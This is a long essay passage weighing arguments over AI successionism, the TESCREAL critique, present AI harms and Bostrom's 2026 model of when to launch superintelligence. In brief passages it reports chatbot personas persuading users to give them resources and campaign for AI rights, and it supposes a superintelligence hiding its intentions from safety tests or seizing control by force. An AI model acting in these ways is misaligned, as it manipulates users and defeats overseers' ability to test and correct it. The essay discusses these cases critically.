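The AI researcher Nina Panickssery rejects the replacement of humanity for a more personal reason. In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), she grants that a theory of value that counted only biological humans would be hard to justify. But she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities. She wouldn't kill or sterilise her family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

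Most parents would understand why a couple might refuse a hospital's offer to swap their newborn for a baby who was certain to be happier. The couple could refuse without being wrong about the other baby's prospects. But partiality has limits. Parents may save their own child before a stranger's, but they may not steal the stranger's medicine. Likewise, a preference for humans can justify refusing to be replaced, but it can't justify keeping conscious machines in misery for convenience.

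A successionist might ask why anyone should feel attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now, who may have as little in common with us as a machine would. Panickssery answers that gradual change is acceptable if each generation endorses the next. Latin turned into Italian in this way, and no generation of speakers lost its language. It would have been different if an invader had banned Latin and taught everyone a better-designed language.

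Endorsement matters only if people give it freely, though. Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, a chatbot far less capable than today's, already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. People raised by much more persuasive machines might endorse almost anything.

Some of the guests in New York hoped to avoid the choice by merging with AI. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this won't happen by default. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he observes that people have never merged with their swords, guns, cars or laptops, although surgeons could have implanted some of these. He also notes that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but that the grandmaster now adds nothing. Humans might stay useful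 for longer in areas less narrow than chess, but a merged being would face the same pressure to leave more and more of the work to its artificial part. De Garis reached a similar conclusion about Cyborgs by counting atoms.

### Keeping what already exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. He held that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. A museum that burned a Rembrandt to make room for a slightly finer painting would misunderstand what valuing a painting involves. It would be treating the Rembrandt as a container for an amount of beauty that any other container could hold as well.

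If this is right, Shiller's comparison of 60 with 90 leaves out the history that the ten billion human lives belong to, with its particular languages, friendships, religions and jokes. A higher score doesn't make up for losing these the way a larger banknote makes up for losing a smaller one.

Cohen didn't think that his bias towards existing things always outweighed an improvement, so a successionist can say that a superintelligence would be so much better than humanity that the bias hardly matters. But Cohen's view is still a reason not to destroy anything unnecessarily, and replacement looks unnecessary if there are ten trillion stars to share. The bias also doesn't extend to everything people have inherited, since some of it, such as malaria and slavery, was never valuable.

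Kulveit also makes a more cautious argument for conservation. People still understand consciousness, meaning and value poorly, so by replacing humanity they might destroy something important without ever knowing it was there.

### Alexander's conditions

Alexander doesn't think the future has to be human. He describes one future in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics and build monuments to their heroes, while humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. He could accept something like that. He contrasts it with a future in which an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

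He hopes for three things in a successor:

- **Consciousness.** Losing it forever might be a total loss.
- **Individuality.** He would be more willing to accept many distinct minds than a single hive mind.
- **Art, philosophy and curiosity.** Any capable machine will study physics because physics is useful, but music may be an accident of the human brain that an efficient machine would lack.

Even if a successor had all of these, Alexander would still resist some takeovers. He imagines an advanced alien fleet coming to kill humanity and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, yet he expects even Larry Page would want to fight them. Alexander objects mainly because the aliens would violate people's rights to life, liberty and property. He adds that if they want to kill everyone, they aren't as superior as they think.

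When Docker asked about leaving room for humans, Faggella agreed that a machine's stated plans for people could be one more test of worthiness, but he wasn't sure how far to trust them. Alexander treats a willingness to take over by force as evidence that the machine is unworthy. This is a better account of worthiness than Faggella's, because it would be strange to call a being morally superior to humans if it lacked the restraint we expect of an ordinary neighbour.

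His conditions leave some questions open. A peaceful takeover could still be unwelcome if people slowly lost all influence, and he doesn't say who would decide that a machine had met the conditions. He concludes that the successors he would accept won't appear by default, and that the work needed to create one is the same work needed before an AI can be trusted with decisions about humanity's future.

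### Why AI builders might find succession appealing

Kulveit instead asks why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. Many people who develop AI know the arguments that it might end in catastrophe, but they want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad about becoming obsolete, afraid of extinction and anxious not to end up on the wrong side of history. Any story that relieves these tensions has an advantage over its rivals. Successionism relieves them very well because it lets AI developers see themselves as heroes who bring about the next stage of life, rather than as people who endanger humanity.

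He thinks people assemble the story from older ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, the comparison of AIs with children, and the belief that history has a direction. He expects the story to appeal most to people closest to the most advanced AI, either in time or through their social circle.

This explanation is plausible, and the guest lists in San Francisco and New York fit it. But they also fit a simpler one, that people who already admire artificial minds choose to work on them. Kulveit offers no measurements. Surveying people about human replacement before they join an AI company, and again a few years later, would help distinguish the two explanations.

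Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't refute it. Some people believe in an afterlife because they fear death, but that doesn't show there isn't one. One commenter complained that Kulveit had analysed his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. The complaint is partly fair, although Kulveit says he is setting aside whether the beliefs are true, and an appendix gives some direct arguments. In one of these, he accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might be desirable one day, then talking as if they had shown that whatever succession is likely to happen will be good.

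His explanation is still useful as a warning that developers should check a theory of the cosmos more carefully than usual if it makes their work heroic.

### Why the proposal can favour delay

Suppose a developer has a machine that will take over if released. There is a 5% chance that it is conscious, in which case its future would be worth 100 times as much as a human one. If it isn't, its future would be worth nothing. The developer can release it, keep humans in charge permanently, or wait until researchers know whether it is conscious and release it only if it is.

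| Choice | Value if conscious (5%) | Value if not (95%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Never release | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Find out first | 100 | 1 | 5.95 |

Someone who cares only about expected value should prefer releasing the machine now to never releasing it, even though it will probably leave the universe without anyone in it. This alarming result illustrates why the people at risk might not want a successionist to make the decision. But finding out first is better still. If humanity survives the wait, this holds even if the research takes up 19% of the entire future, or 190 million years on Bostrom's timescale of a billion years.

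The result depends on the research having a real chance of success. If nobody could ever learn whether machines are conscious, waiting for the answer would mean never releasing the machine. McAleese's point about dangers other than AI also applies here. A successionist who wants to hurry therefore has to show that these dangers are large or that the research is hopeless, and the size of the universe is not evidence for either claim.

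Faggella reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He doesn't want to take "the first thing that smells like strong AI" and make it as powerful as possible, because an unworthy successor would defeat the purpose. A race is a particularly bad way to find a worthy one because it rewards whoever spends the least time checking for worthiness.

His tests also come too late to be much of a safeguard. A machine that could produce a spaceship out of thin air wouldn't need anyone's permission to take control. Developers would have to learn to recognise a worthy successor, and to stop an unworthy one, while the machines were still weak enough for people to refuse them.

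## The charge that cosmic aims distract from present harm

The machines that Faggella and his guests argue about don't exist yet, but Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, think the hope of building them is already hurting people. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they ask why so many companies treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do any intellectual task, as obviously desirable. They answer that the goal comes from a family of movements descended from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

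### Seven movements under one name

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements.

| Movement | Central idea |
| --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order should grow without limit, mainly through free markets |
| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself so fast that it brings a sudden break in human history |
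| Cosmism | Humanity's successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better, especially about AI |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Influencing the far future is a key moral priority |

(Cosmism here means the version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published in 2010, not de Garis's, though the two have a lot in common.)

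At Truthdig's online event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that an acronym was needed because listing every influential person's beliefs and affiliations made the paper unmanageable. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, helped found longtermism and has close ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists.

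Gebru and Torres make three claims about the bundle, any one of which could be true even if the other two were false. They say that its movements share an ancestry in eugenics, that its followers neglect present harms, and that the pursuit of AGI is itself harmful.

### What the ancestry shows

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* covers the history of eugenics and transhumanism. The scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. From 1909 to 1979, California sterilised people whom officials considered unfit. The biologist Julian Huxley, a grandson of the Huxley who complained about appeals to evolution, promoted the idea of "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

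Gebru and Torres call the older movement first-wave eugenics. It tried to change the population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. In their view, transhumanism belongs to a second wave, whose supporters hope to improve people within one generation through genetic engineering and other new technology. Gebru expected only an indirect connection between eugenics and AGI, and was surprised by how direct it was. In 2007 Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI, and his aim was "transhuman AGI".

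The connection is direct for transhumanism but much weaker for effective altruism, which began with a focus on global poverty. Torres replies that discriminatory attitudes also appear in effective altruism, and points out that Singer, whose work inspired many effective altruists, defended killing some disabled newborns.

*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, calls the argument from ancestry a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by where it came from. It points out that by the same reasoning, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist. The objection is sound, though limited. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers routinely use to measure bias in AI, and few people would call his eugenics a reason to stop.

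An origin can still be a reason to check whether the old attitudes have survived, and Gebru and Torres say they have. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, lists their examples, including support for Charles Murray's writing on race and intelligence and a general preoccupation with IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring scheme that took points away from candidates with an IQ of 100. This is a good reason to distrust some people's judgement about who would flourish in their utopia, but it doesn't affect whether Bostrom is right about the trade-off between delay and safety.

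A better objection is to the content of some cosmic arguments, whatever their origins. These arguments rank beings by their abilities and conclude that the lower ones should make way for the higher. De Garis did this when he measured an artilect's worth in human lives, and Shiller did something similar when he proposed replacing humans with happier beings. Anyone who thinks eugenics was wrong because it treated people as stock to improve can reject both arguments for the same reason. But the objection doesn't apply to a longtermist who wants humanity to survive and counts every person equally.

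### Allies who want opposite things

The label covers people who disagree sharply about what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Rationalist website LessWrong, considers doom from AGI more or less certain and has endorsed military strikes on rogue data centres if nothing else would stop it. The accelerationists, whose view Gebru and Torres treat as a variant of the bundle, want to build AGI faster.

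DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, quotes Torres's answer that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be a fair description of their hopes, but the two groups disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and that disagreement matters far more to the people AI will affect.

Some critics of the TESCREAL label are not Rationalists. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, attacked it from the left in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They accept that the futurist philosophies have flaws, but call the label an excuse for "lazy scholarship" that treats a complicated set of ideas as one. They were still disputing it two years later on the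 podcast Bungacast, in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

Torres has since said that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists. This makes the label fairer but less informative. If people qualify only by caring about AGI or the far future, it is unsurprising that TESCREALists care about AGI.

*TESCREAL*, a later reference article by Torres, claims that the AGI race arose "to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". The history of the companies' founding supports this claim better than critics of the TESCREAL label usually admit. Demis Hassabis secured an investment in DeepMind from the billionaire Peter Thiel after a conference on the singularity in 2010. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI at its founding. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies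 of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism. Without such people, the leading laboratories might have started later or not at all.

But the same history is a much weaker explanation for the race after AI began to make money. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. Microsoft, which had software to sell, reportedly invested $10 billion in 2023, over 300 times as much. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says AGI itself has become central to the companies' marketing. If everyone who hopes to settle the galaxy left the industry, the companies would still have customers, shareholders and competitors.

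### What the pursuit costs now

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the link to Galton. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, and they can test a program that detects crop disease because they know which crops and diseases it should recognise. A system meant to do anything has no such list, so nobody can say when the testing is complete. Its builders also disagree about what it is. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while Goertzel and his co-editor wanted a program with its own worries and feelings.

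Their example is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public version after three days because users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass.

A defender can reply that ordinary computers are general too, and that testers can check an AI model for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, without listing everything it might do. That is true, but these tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Gebru and Torres's argument is therefore a good reason to limit what a general system may do until people understand it better. It is also very close to what the doomers say about superintelligence, though Gebru and Torres put the doomers in the bundle.

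*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a related argument about science that doesn't depend on accusing anyone of eugenics. If researchers all aim at human-level intelligence, they may stop asking which goals are worth pursuing and who should choose them.

The harms Gebru and Torres list mostly affect people with little say in the matter. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and that the work left some of them "mentally scarred". Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, lost potential investors who thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages.

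Effects on jobs and users have become easier to measure since then. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford published a study of payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. The timing is consistent with AI causing the decline, but also with technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and then stopping. That October, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no visible disruption in the American labour market as a whole.

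In the same month, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure shows how many vulnerable people a badly designed answer could reach. It doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because most of them may well have been in trouble before they opened the program.

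These are serious problems, but it is harder to show that the pursuit of AGI caused them. A company that only wanted to sell a popular chatbot would also need cheap labelling, and social media companies were paying people poorly to look at horrible material before OpenAI did. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) compares predictions about superintelligence with religious prophecies of the end of the world, and argues that the promise of a digital heaven hides the inequality that AI already produces. Thelot's examples are facial recognition that misidentifies black and brown faces, predictive policing, and hiring software that excludes disabled applicants. But these are all narrow tools with a defined job, which is the kind of system Gebru and Torres recommend. A defined job makes a tool easier to test, but somebody still has to decide whether the job is worth doing and work out whom it might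 hurt.

Energy use is more clearly linked to AGI. A general model has to be far larger than a program that does one thing, so using it for a simple task wastes power. And investors abandoned Lesan because they believed that one machine would soon do everything.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

When an interviewer asked Tegmark about present harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". An early draft by Greaves and MacAskill suggested that people could often begin by ignoring the next century or more. They later dropped the suggestion, but critics understandably suspect that people who think about extinction stop noticing anything else.

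Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

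The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces a post in which Hoes listed bias, misinformation and job losses among the threats people put first.

A finding of no effect means little unless the experiment could have detected one. A sample of this size allows groups of around a thousand people, and comparing two such groups will usually detect a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation, equivalent to a change of about a centimetre in average height. So the experiments were large enough to rule out a headline causing a big distraction, though perhaps not a very small one.

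These surveys measure attention after a brief exposure, not budgets or laws. A respondent can rate every danger highly, but an editor has only one front page and a minister has time for only a few bills. Years of headlines might also have effects that a few minutes of reading don't. Gilardi drew a modest conclusion, saying in the University of Zurich's account that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'" and that people need to understand both kinds of risk.

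Warnings of extinction may not hold attention well in any case. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily relate the danger to their own lives. Concern rises when warnings are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If this is right, a campaigner who mainly fears extinction would do well to talk about unemployment, and the campaigns against extinction and present harm would help each other.

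### Laws and budgets

Politicians might be distracted even if the public isn't. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think that stories about extinction have already influenced policy and hinder the regulation of present harms. They cite a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the risk of extinction from AI. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models.

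These examples show that the stories reached politicians, but not that they displaced other concerns. The rest of the study, a review of 81 academic papers, couldn't show this either, because Bareis and his colleagues chose only papers mainly about existential risk. They found many speculative claims and little about the power of large companies. That is a fair criticism of those papers, but it doesn't show how much other work researchers would have done without them. Bareis and his colleagues also treat Vice President JD Vance's ties to Thiel and Andreessen as having moved existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to believe of Andreessen, who wants less regulation and dismisses the risk.

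California is a useful test because legislators there considered both kinds of law at once. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after signing 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days. Several dealt with deepfakes, the faked images and recordings that people use for sexual abuse and to deceive voters. In autumn 2025 he signed a law on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, and two weeks later he signed one that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide.

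The European Union's AI Act followed a similar course. The Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as a law about uses of AI such as hiring and policing. By 2024 legislators had added rules for powerful general models, but they kept the rules about hiring and policing and still banned practices such as social scoring. These provisions survived, which suggests that any distraction was not large, though legislators might have done even more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

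Gebru and Torres have better evidence for a different complaint, that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to regulate AI and signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, arguing that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. A company can hold both positions sincerely, but it gets credit for worrying about a distant danger while it resists rules that would bind it now.

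Cosmic aims seem most likely to distract from present harm when the two compete for money, because nobody can spend the same dollar twice. A donor who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's comparison will move $100 from bed nets to AI safety, and children in malarial regions may die as a result. Moving the money neglects a present harm, however strong the philosophical case for it. But the money comes from work on malaria rather than from work on the present harms of AI, such as biased hiring software.

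Gebru has said that the movement is in effect preventing her from doing her job, because by 2023 people with these beliefs were behind so much of AI's funding. But money for her side of the debate has also grown. In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to give ordinary people more influence over how AI develops. This growth is difficult to reconcile with the idea that one cause has deprived the other of money, though it doesn't show that the division is fair, since funding for work on existential risk has grown as well.

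Lesan's experience suggests that Gebru and Torres are partly right that cosmic aims divert money, but that the doomers are the wrong people to blame. Its investors were impressed by what OpenAI and Meta promised AI could do, not afraid that it would kill everyone. The optimistic half of the cosmic argument, which is also the half that sells products, seems to have diverted much more money than the frightening half.

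### Leo XIV and human dignity

Every argument so far in this dispute depends on how much harm AI does and to whom. If the companies paid their labellers well, fixed the biased software and protected vulnerable users, much of Gebru and Torres's case against them would disappear, but an objection from the Catholic Church would remain.

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, on 15 May 2026. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers' rights to fair wages and to form associations during the industrial revolution. The present pope chose his name partly because of *Rerum Novarum*. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that AI was part of another industrial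 revolution and raised new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour".

That January, under Pope Francis, the Vatican had published a note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, that explained what it means by dignity. The note holds that a person's worth does not depend on skills, intelligence or success, because it comes from being created in the image of God. If that is true, no number of operations per second could make an artilect worth a trillion people, and a person who can no longer think clearly matters as much as a Nobel laureate. On this view, grading people made eugenics wrong even when it harmed nobody's health.

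The note distinguishes transhumanists from posthumanists, who expect technology to change people so much that they may no longer be human. It objects that both treat the body as an obstacle, when the body is part of who a person is. ("Posthumanism" is a slippery word. When a reader of *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?* proposed it as a replacement for TESCREAL, the reply was that academics already use it for something completely different.)

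The note describes science as a way for people to work with God in improving creation, and expects AI to help doctors make diagnoses and bring good care to more patients. It opposes handing moral decisions to machines, but not technology itself, and warns that people who look to AI for what they once sought from God will end up worshipping something they made.

A secular reply is that the argument assumes a God many people don't believe in. Without God, dignity may not add much. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that it is a "useless concept" in medical ethics because it means nothing more than respect for persons and their choices. If she is right, an adult who freely chooses a brain implant doesn't violate dignity, but someone who forbids that choice might.

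But many people who aren't religious believe that a brilliant person's life is worth no more than anyone else's. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that all human beings are born equal in dignity, without saying why. A secular defender of dignity can start from that claim, just as a utilitarian starts from the claim that suffering is bad. So the objection to ranking people doesn't require a religious foundation, but without one it leaves open who else might have dignity. Bostrom argued in 2005 that posthumans could have it too, without people losing theirs. The Church can reject this because it ties dignity to the union of body and soul. A secular defender who ties dignity to reason or feeling would find it much harder to exclude a machine that had both.

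The objection about the body is less convincing. Catholics accept vaccines, which give healthy people a power that nature didn't, and pacemakers, which put a machine inside the chest. The Church distinguishes healing from attempts to escape the human condition, which clearly separates a hip replacement from uploading a mind to a computer. But a drug that kept people healthy to the age of 150 would be hard to classify, and someone who wants it may love having a body and want to keep it.

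The principle of dignity rules out treating a Kenyan labeller as a mere means to a glorious future. But it gives little help in deciding how to divide $100 between protecting children from malaria and protecting everyone from extinction, since all of them have dignity. It is also compatible with wanting a superintelligence for the sake of people who are ill or dying today, provided that its builders don't treat everyone else as expendable.

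## Bostrom's 2026 case for superintelligence from the interests of living people

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from February 2026, Bostrom asks how much extinction risk people alive today should accept for that chance.

Bostrom counts only people who already exist, leaving out future generations, digital minds and the settlement of other galaxies. This removes the vast future that made long delays worthwhile in his 2003 paper. For many of the numbers he tries, the best policy for people alive today is to build superintelligence soon.

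Writers who oppose the AI race often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to dangerous heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. He is right that doing nothing isn't safe either, but the comparison is misleading because surgery endangers only the patient, while the AI race could kill everyone.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the argument compares two life expectancies. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that if superintelligence succeeded, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at roughly 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

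Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Even a 90% chance of extinction would pass this test, since a tenth of 1,400 years is 140. The limit is much lower if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to cure. Then (1 − x) × 60 must exceed 40, so x must be below 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

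These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching, a choice hardly anyone faces. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, seem on Bostrom's reading to favour building a superintelligence eventually. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year. A person can expect 40 more years if nobody ever launches, 700 if someone launches now, and about 910 if everyone waits nine years first. The 50% risk is well below the 97% limit, but launching now gives each person 210 fewer expected years than waiting. When a critic on the forum LessWrong took 97% to be an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied that calling it acceptable could be highly misleading.

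### How long to wait

In his second model, Bostrom considers when to launch. With each year of delay, about one person in 40 dies before the launch, but the machine becomes slightly safer for everyone else. If the danger is high, the extra safety outweighs the deaths at first. As the machine gets safer, less risk is left to remove, and eventually the deaths outweigh the extra safety.

Bostrom gives a formula for the best launch date. Rearranging it shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

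(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly risk afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research shrinks the danger. If the danger falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should come at a risk of 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% gets there in about 8 months. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years.

These waiting times are among those in Bostrom's main table:

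| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research is very fast, the wait is short, but if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. If research reduces the risk by 1% a year, launching is justified under the formula at a risk of 69%. So the worse researchers are at making the machine safe, the more danger living people should accept. This follows from the arithmetic, but it is an uncomfortable guide for a company that also decides how much to spend on safety.

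One commenter worried that the wait would never end, since next year's living people would repeat the calculation and postpone the launch again. That won't happen if the risk really falls, because the level of risk at which they should launch stays the same. But Bostrom does worry that if the people in charge are always neither very old nor very sick, each new group of them may have its own reasons to wait for decades.

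### Impatience and caution

The first two models value a year of life in the thirty-third century as much as a year of life now. Many people care less about distant years, even in their own lives. If each year counts about 3% less than the one before, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years when the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years when it starts at 50%.

The same 3% discount rate has a much larger effect on the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. It makes a life expectancy of 1,400 years worth about 33 years at today's value, and one of 40 years worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%. The discount here reflects impatience about one's own life, which people plainly have, so Ord's objection to discounting other people's well-being doesn't settle whether to apply it.

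The prospect of a better life after the launch, by contrast, favors launching sooner. If life would be twice as good and people still discount at 3%, they should launch immediately at a risk of 20% and wait 6.7 years at 50%. Bostrom shows that even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching immediately at every level of risk, because people would then care above all about living to see it. If safety improves by 10% a year, they should still wait when the risk is above about 34%.

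People may also be cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them. Bostrom accounts for this by having each extra year of life add less value than the one before. Under his middle setting, which comes from research in health economics, a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good. Combined with the discounting and the better quality of life, this lengthens the best wait from zero to 1.1 years at a starting risk of 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years at 50%.

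This isn't very cautious. Someone with that curve would still take a coin flip between immediate death and slightly more than two and a half times their remaining life, which many people would surely refuse. And if the risk starts at 50%, the launch still carries about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

### A short pause before deployment

So far, safety research in the model has been equally productive every year. Bostrom expects it to go much faster once a machine capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help. He supposes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for one more year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

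In Bostrom's table, if a superintelligence were ready today, people should wait 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%. Each pause ends exactly when research enters a slower stage. Bostrom chose the lengths of the stages himself, so the table supports a short pause only if his guesses are roughly right.

Suppose the machine is still five years away, the risk is 20%, and safety improves by only 5% a year until it arrives. If developers could build it immediately, Bostrom's calculation favours doing so and then waiting 1.3 years to launch it, because researchers would have the real machine sooner. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

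In this model a machine is dangerous only when someone launches it. De Garis's Terrans thought that even testing such a machine could cause a disaster, and if they are right, the danger starts during testing, before any launch. Competition would also make it hard to pause. Bostrom says that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it couldn't pause for 1.3 years on its own without losing its lead. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Without an agreement like this, developers may follow his advice to build the machine quickly and then be unable to pause before launching it.

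He also models safety tests. A machine with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so it usually passes. Tests still help, but sometimes by shortening the wait rather than reducing the risk. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results persuade people to launch sooner. A superintelligence that understood the tests might also hide its intentions, and passing would then be much weaker evidence of safety.

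### The old, the young and the worst off

Using an average of 40 remaining years of life hides conflicts between living people's interests. Suppose each person's yearly risk of death is constant, as in Bostrom's model, and the danger from launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Someone with eight years left then does best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left does best with a wait of almost 13 years.

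Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off favors launching superintelligence earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that this doesn't fully make up for their shorter life expectancy.

Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so the young should come first. He concedes that this view would make the best wait significantly longer, but argues that old age is now full of illness and loss, which a successful superintelligence would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

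The study suggests that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. The argument from priority also assumes that the new medicine would reach the poor, and a commenter pointed out that it might reach only billionaires. If about 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, the world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be about one in 80,000. Bostrom mentions that some people might gain more than others from a launch, but leaves most such questions out of his paper.

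### The risk estimates of 2026

Using any of these tables requires knowing how dangerous a launch would be today and how fast that danger is falling. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment science), gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. He judged current models to be low-risk.

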